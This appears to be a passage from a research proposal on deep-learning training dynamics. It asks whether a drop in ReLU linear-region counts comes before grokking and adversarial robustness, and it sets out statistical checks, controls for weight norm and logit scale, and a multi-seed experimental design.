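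Repeating the experiment with GELU networks, but penalising the bend measure instead, would help distinguish the shared-phase hypothesis from the ReLU-geometry hypothesis. An effect in both ReLU and GELU networks would favour a shared phase.

### Does the fall come first?

Humayun and colleagues do not test statistically whether the second descent comes first, and a correlation between the two curves would not show that it does. In the invented example below, a count falls and accuracy rises over seven checkpoints spaced about evenly in log-time.

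| Step | Count | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 300 | 88 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 34 |
| 3,000 | 68 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 48 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 70 |

The correlation between the count and accuracy is −0.997, but the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next is exactly zero. When the count falls by more than its average of 10, accuracy is no more likely to rise by more than its own average. The first correlation is strong only because both curves have a steady trend, and almost any other quantity with a trend, including the step number on a log scale, would correlate about as strongly with accuracy. Comparing the changes removes the trend, but it can miss a real effect that is slow and steady. A single run therefore cannot settle the question, however many checkpoints it has.

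Different seeds provide independent evidence. For each seed, the analysis would estimate the step at which the count begins its final fall and the step at which accuracy begins its late rise. Both should be defined in the same way and in advance, for example as the step at which the curve has completed 10% of its total late change. If the count had no tendency to lead, it would come first in 15 or more of 20 seeds only about 2% of the time. The analysis should also check whether robustness appears later in seeds where the count falls later, because a count that fell at step 5,000 in every run could always come first without predicting when robustness appears.

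Manir and Rupa's results show why a few seeds are not enough. Four of their two-layer networks, which differed only in the seed, grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fifth did not grok within 400,000. The average of the first four is 72,000, which is not close to any of them. Taking the ratio of the two change points within each seed keeps the slow run from dominating the result. The checkpoints also have to be close together. These times are all multiples of 2,000 steps, so a lead of 1,000 steps could have gone unnoticed.

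A warning can use only measurements made up to that point in the run. For example, it could announce a late change when the count drops 10% below its highest value since memorisation. In the MNIST runs with scaled initial weights, the first dip might trigger this rule too early. The random-label runs and the networks that never grok would show how often it gives a false alarm.

Even if the count reliably started to fall before accuracy started to rise, that would not prove that the borders cause the change in accuracy. Suppose the weight norm falls steadily, the count starts to fall when the norm reaches 60, and accuracy starts to rise when the norm reaches 55. The count would then change first in every seed, and accuracy would rise later in seeds where the count fell later, even though the count had no effect on accuracy.

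### Holding the norm and the logit scale fixed

Holding the weight norm fixed during training gives a clearer answer than adjusting for it statistically, for instance by comparing seeds with the same norm. Runs with the same settings follow similar paths, so there may be too little independent variation for a statistical adjustment to separate the norm from the region count.

Networks still grok when their weight norm is held fixed, so a control could test whether local complexity still falls before grokking in those runs. If it did, a falling norm could not be the common cause of the drop in complexity and the grokking. If local complexity stayed level while the network grokked, its fall in ordinary runs would probably be a by-product of shrinking weights.

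Truong's temperature experiment could then test the role of the logit scale. At a relative norm of 1.15, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 brings grokking forward from step 12,600 to step 3,450. If the region count fell at the same step at both temperatures, it would not be tracking grokking. If the fall shifted with grokking, the count could belong to a shared phase or depend on the logit scale, and only moving the region borders directly would distinguish these explanations. The count would add little as a predictor here, because the logit scale alone explains 97% of the variation in log grokking time across 12 combinations of norm and temperature.

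*Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* provides some evidence against the logit scale as the cause of the late fall in the count on MNIST. Its MNIST experiments used squared error with targets of 0 and 1, and the count still fell late. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot the target, so the logits cannot keep growing as they do with cross-entropy. Those experiments did not measure robustness, so the logit scale could still explain why accuracy under PGD rises in networks trained with cross-entropy.

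In a network with layer normalisation, the total weight norm is the wrong quantity to hold fixed, because normalisation cancels the scale of most weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that when the training set size changed, the total norm at grokking varied by 15% to 17%, while the norm of the last layer, which sets the logit scale, varied by only 3% to 5%.

Repeating a few runs at higher numerical precision would show whether rounding errors contribute to late changes in local complexity. When Truong held the norm 25% above its usual value, networks grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic but not within 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors apparently helped cause the transition in the 32-bit runs.

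### A design that could decide between the hypotheses

The main experiment would combine the following settings, with 20 seeds for each combination:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Activation | GELU(αz)/α with α = 1, 10 and 100, and ReLU |
| Normalisation | None, batch normalisation, layer normalisation |
| Task | 1,000 MNIST images with correct labels; the same images with random labels; modular addition with enough weight decay to grok; modular addition with too little |

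This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 960 runs. One of Manir and Rupa's 400,000-step runs took 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. At that rate, training all 960 would take about a week on one such machine, not counting the measurements. Another 40 runs would compare linear and ReLU networks on the Gaussian regression task. Pilot runs with other seeds would be used to choose the weight decay for each activation and normalisation.

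At about a hundred checkpoints, evenly spaced in log-time, each run would record:

- the crossing count at zero and at one standard deviation, with fixed batch statistics and a radius suited to the space of the neighbourhood;
- the bend measure, and the absolute deviation of the output from a straight line over the same short distances;
- the slope and margin at each data point, the weight norm and the logit scale;
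- test accuracy and, on MNIST, accuracy under PGD with a rescaled last layer and under a gradient-free attack.

LMN and the Jacobian norm could be added at fewer checkpoints.

The causal experiments need only ReLU networks without normalisation, at α = 1. The three groups with an added penalty or reward on correctly labelled MNIST require 120 runs, and three temperatures at a fixed norm on modular addition require another 120. In the MNIST groups, rescaling the weights and adjusting the temperature after each step would make the weight norm and logit scale match those of the runs without a penalty throughout training.

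Results may differ between the two tasks. For example, the count could track robustness on images but be unrelated to grokking on addition, where the points between valid inputs do not affect accuracy. Each hypothesis therefore needs to be judged separately on each task, using criteria fixed before the runs begin.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shared phase | GELU or layer-normalised networks grok or become robust, but the bend measure falls first in fewer than 15 of 20 seeds. On addition, it would also count against the hypothesis if the measure fell equally early in networks that never grok. |
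| ReLU geometry | The bend measure falls first in at least 15 of 20 seeds in GELU networks as well, and penalising it on MNIST makes GELU networks robust sooner. |
| Common cause | With the weight norm, logit scale and slope relative to the margin matched to the control runs, pushing the borders away still makes networks robust sooner, and the placebo penalty does not. |
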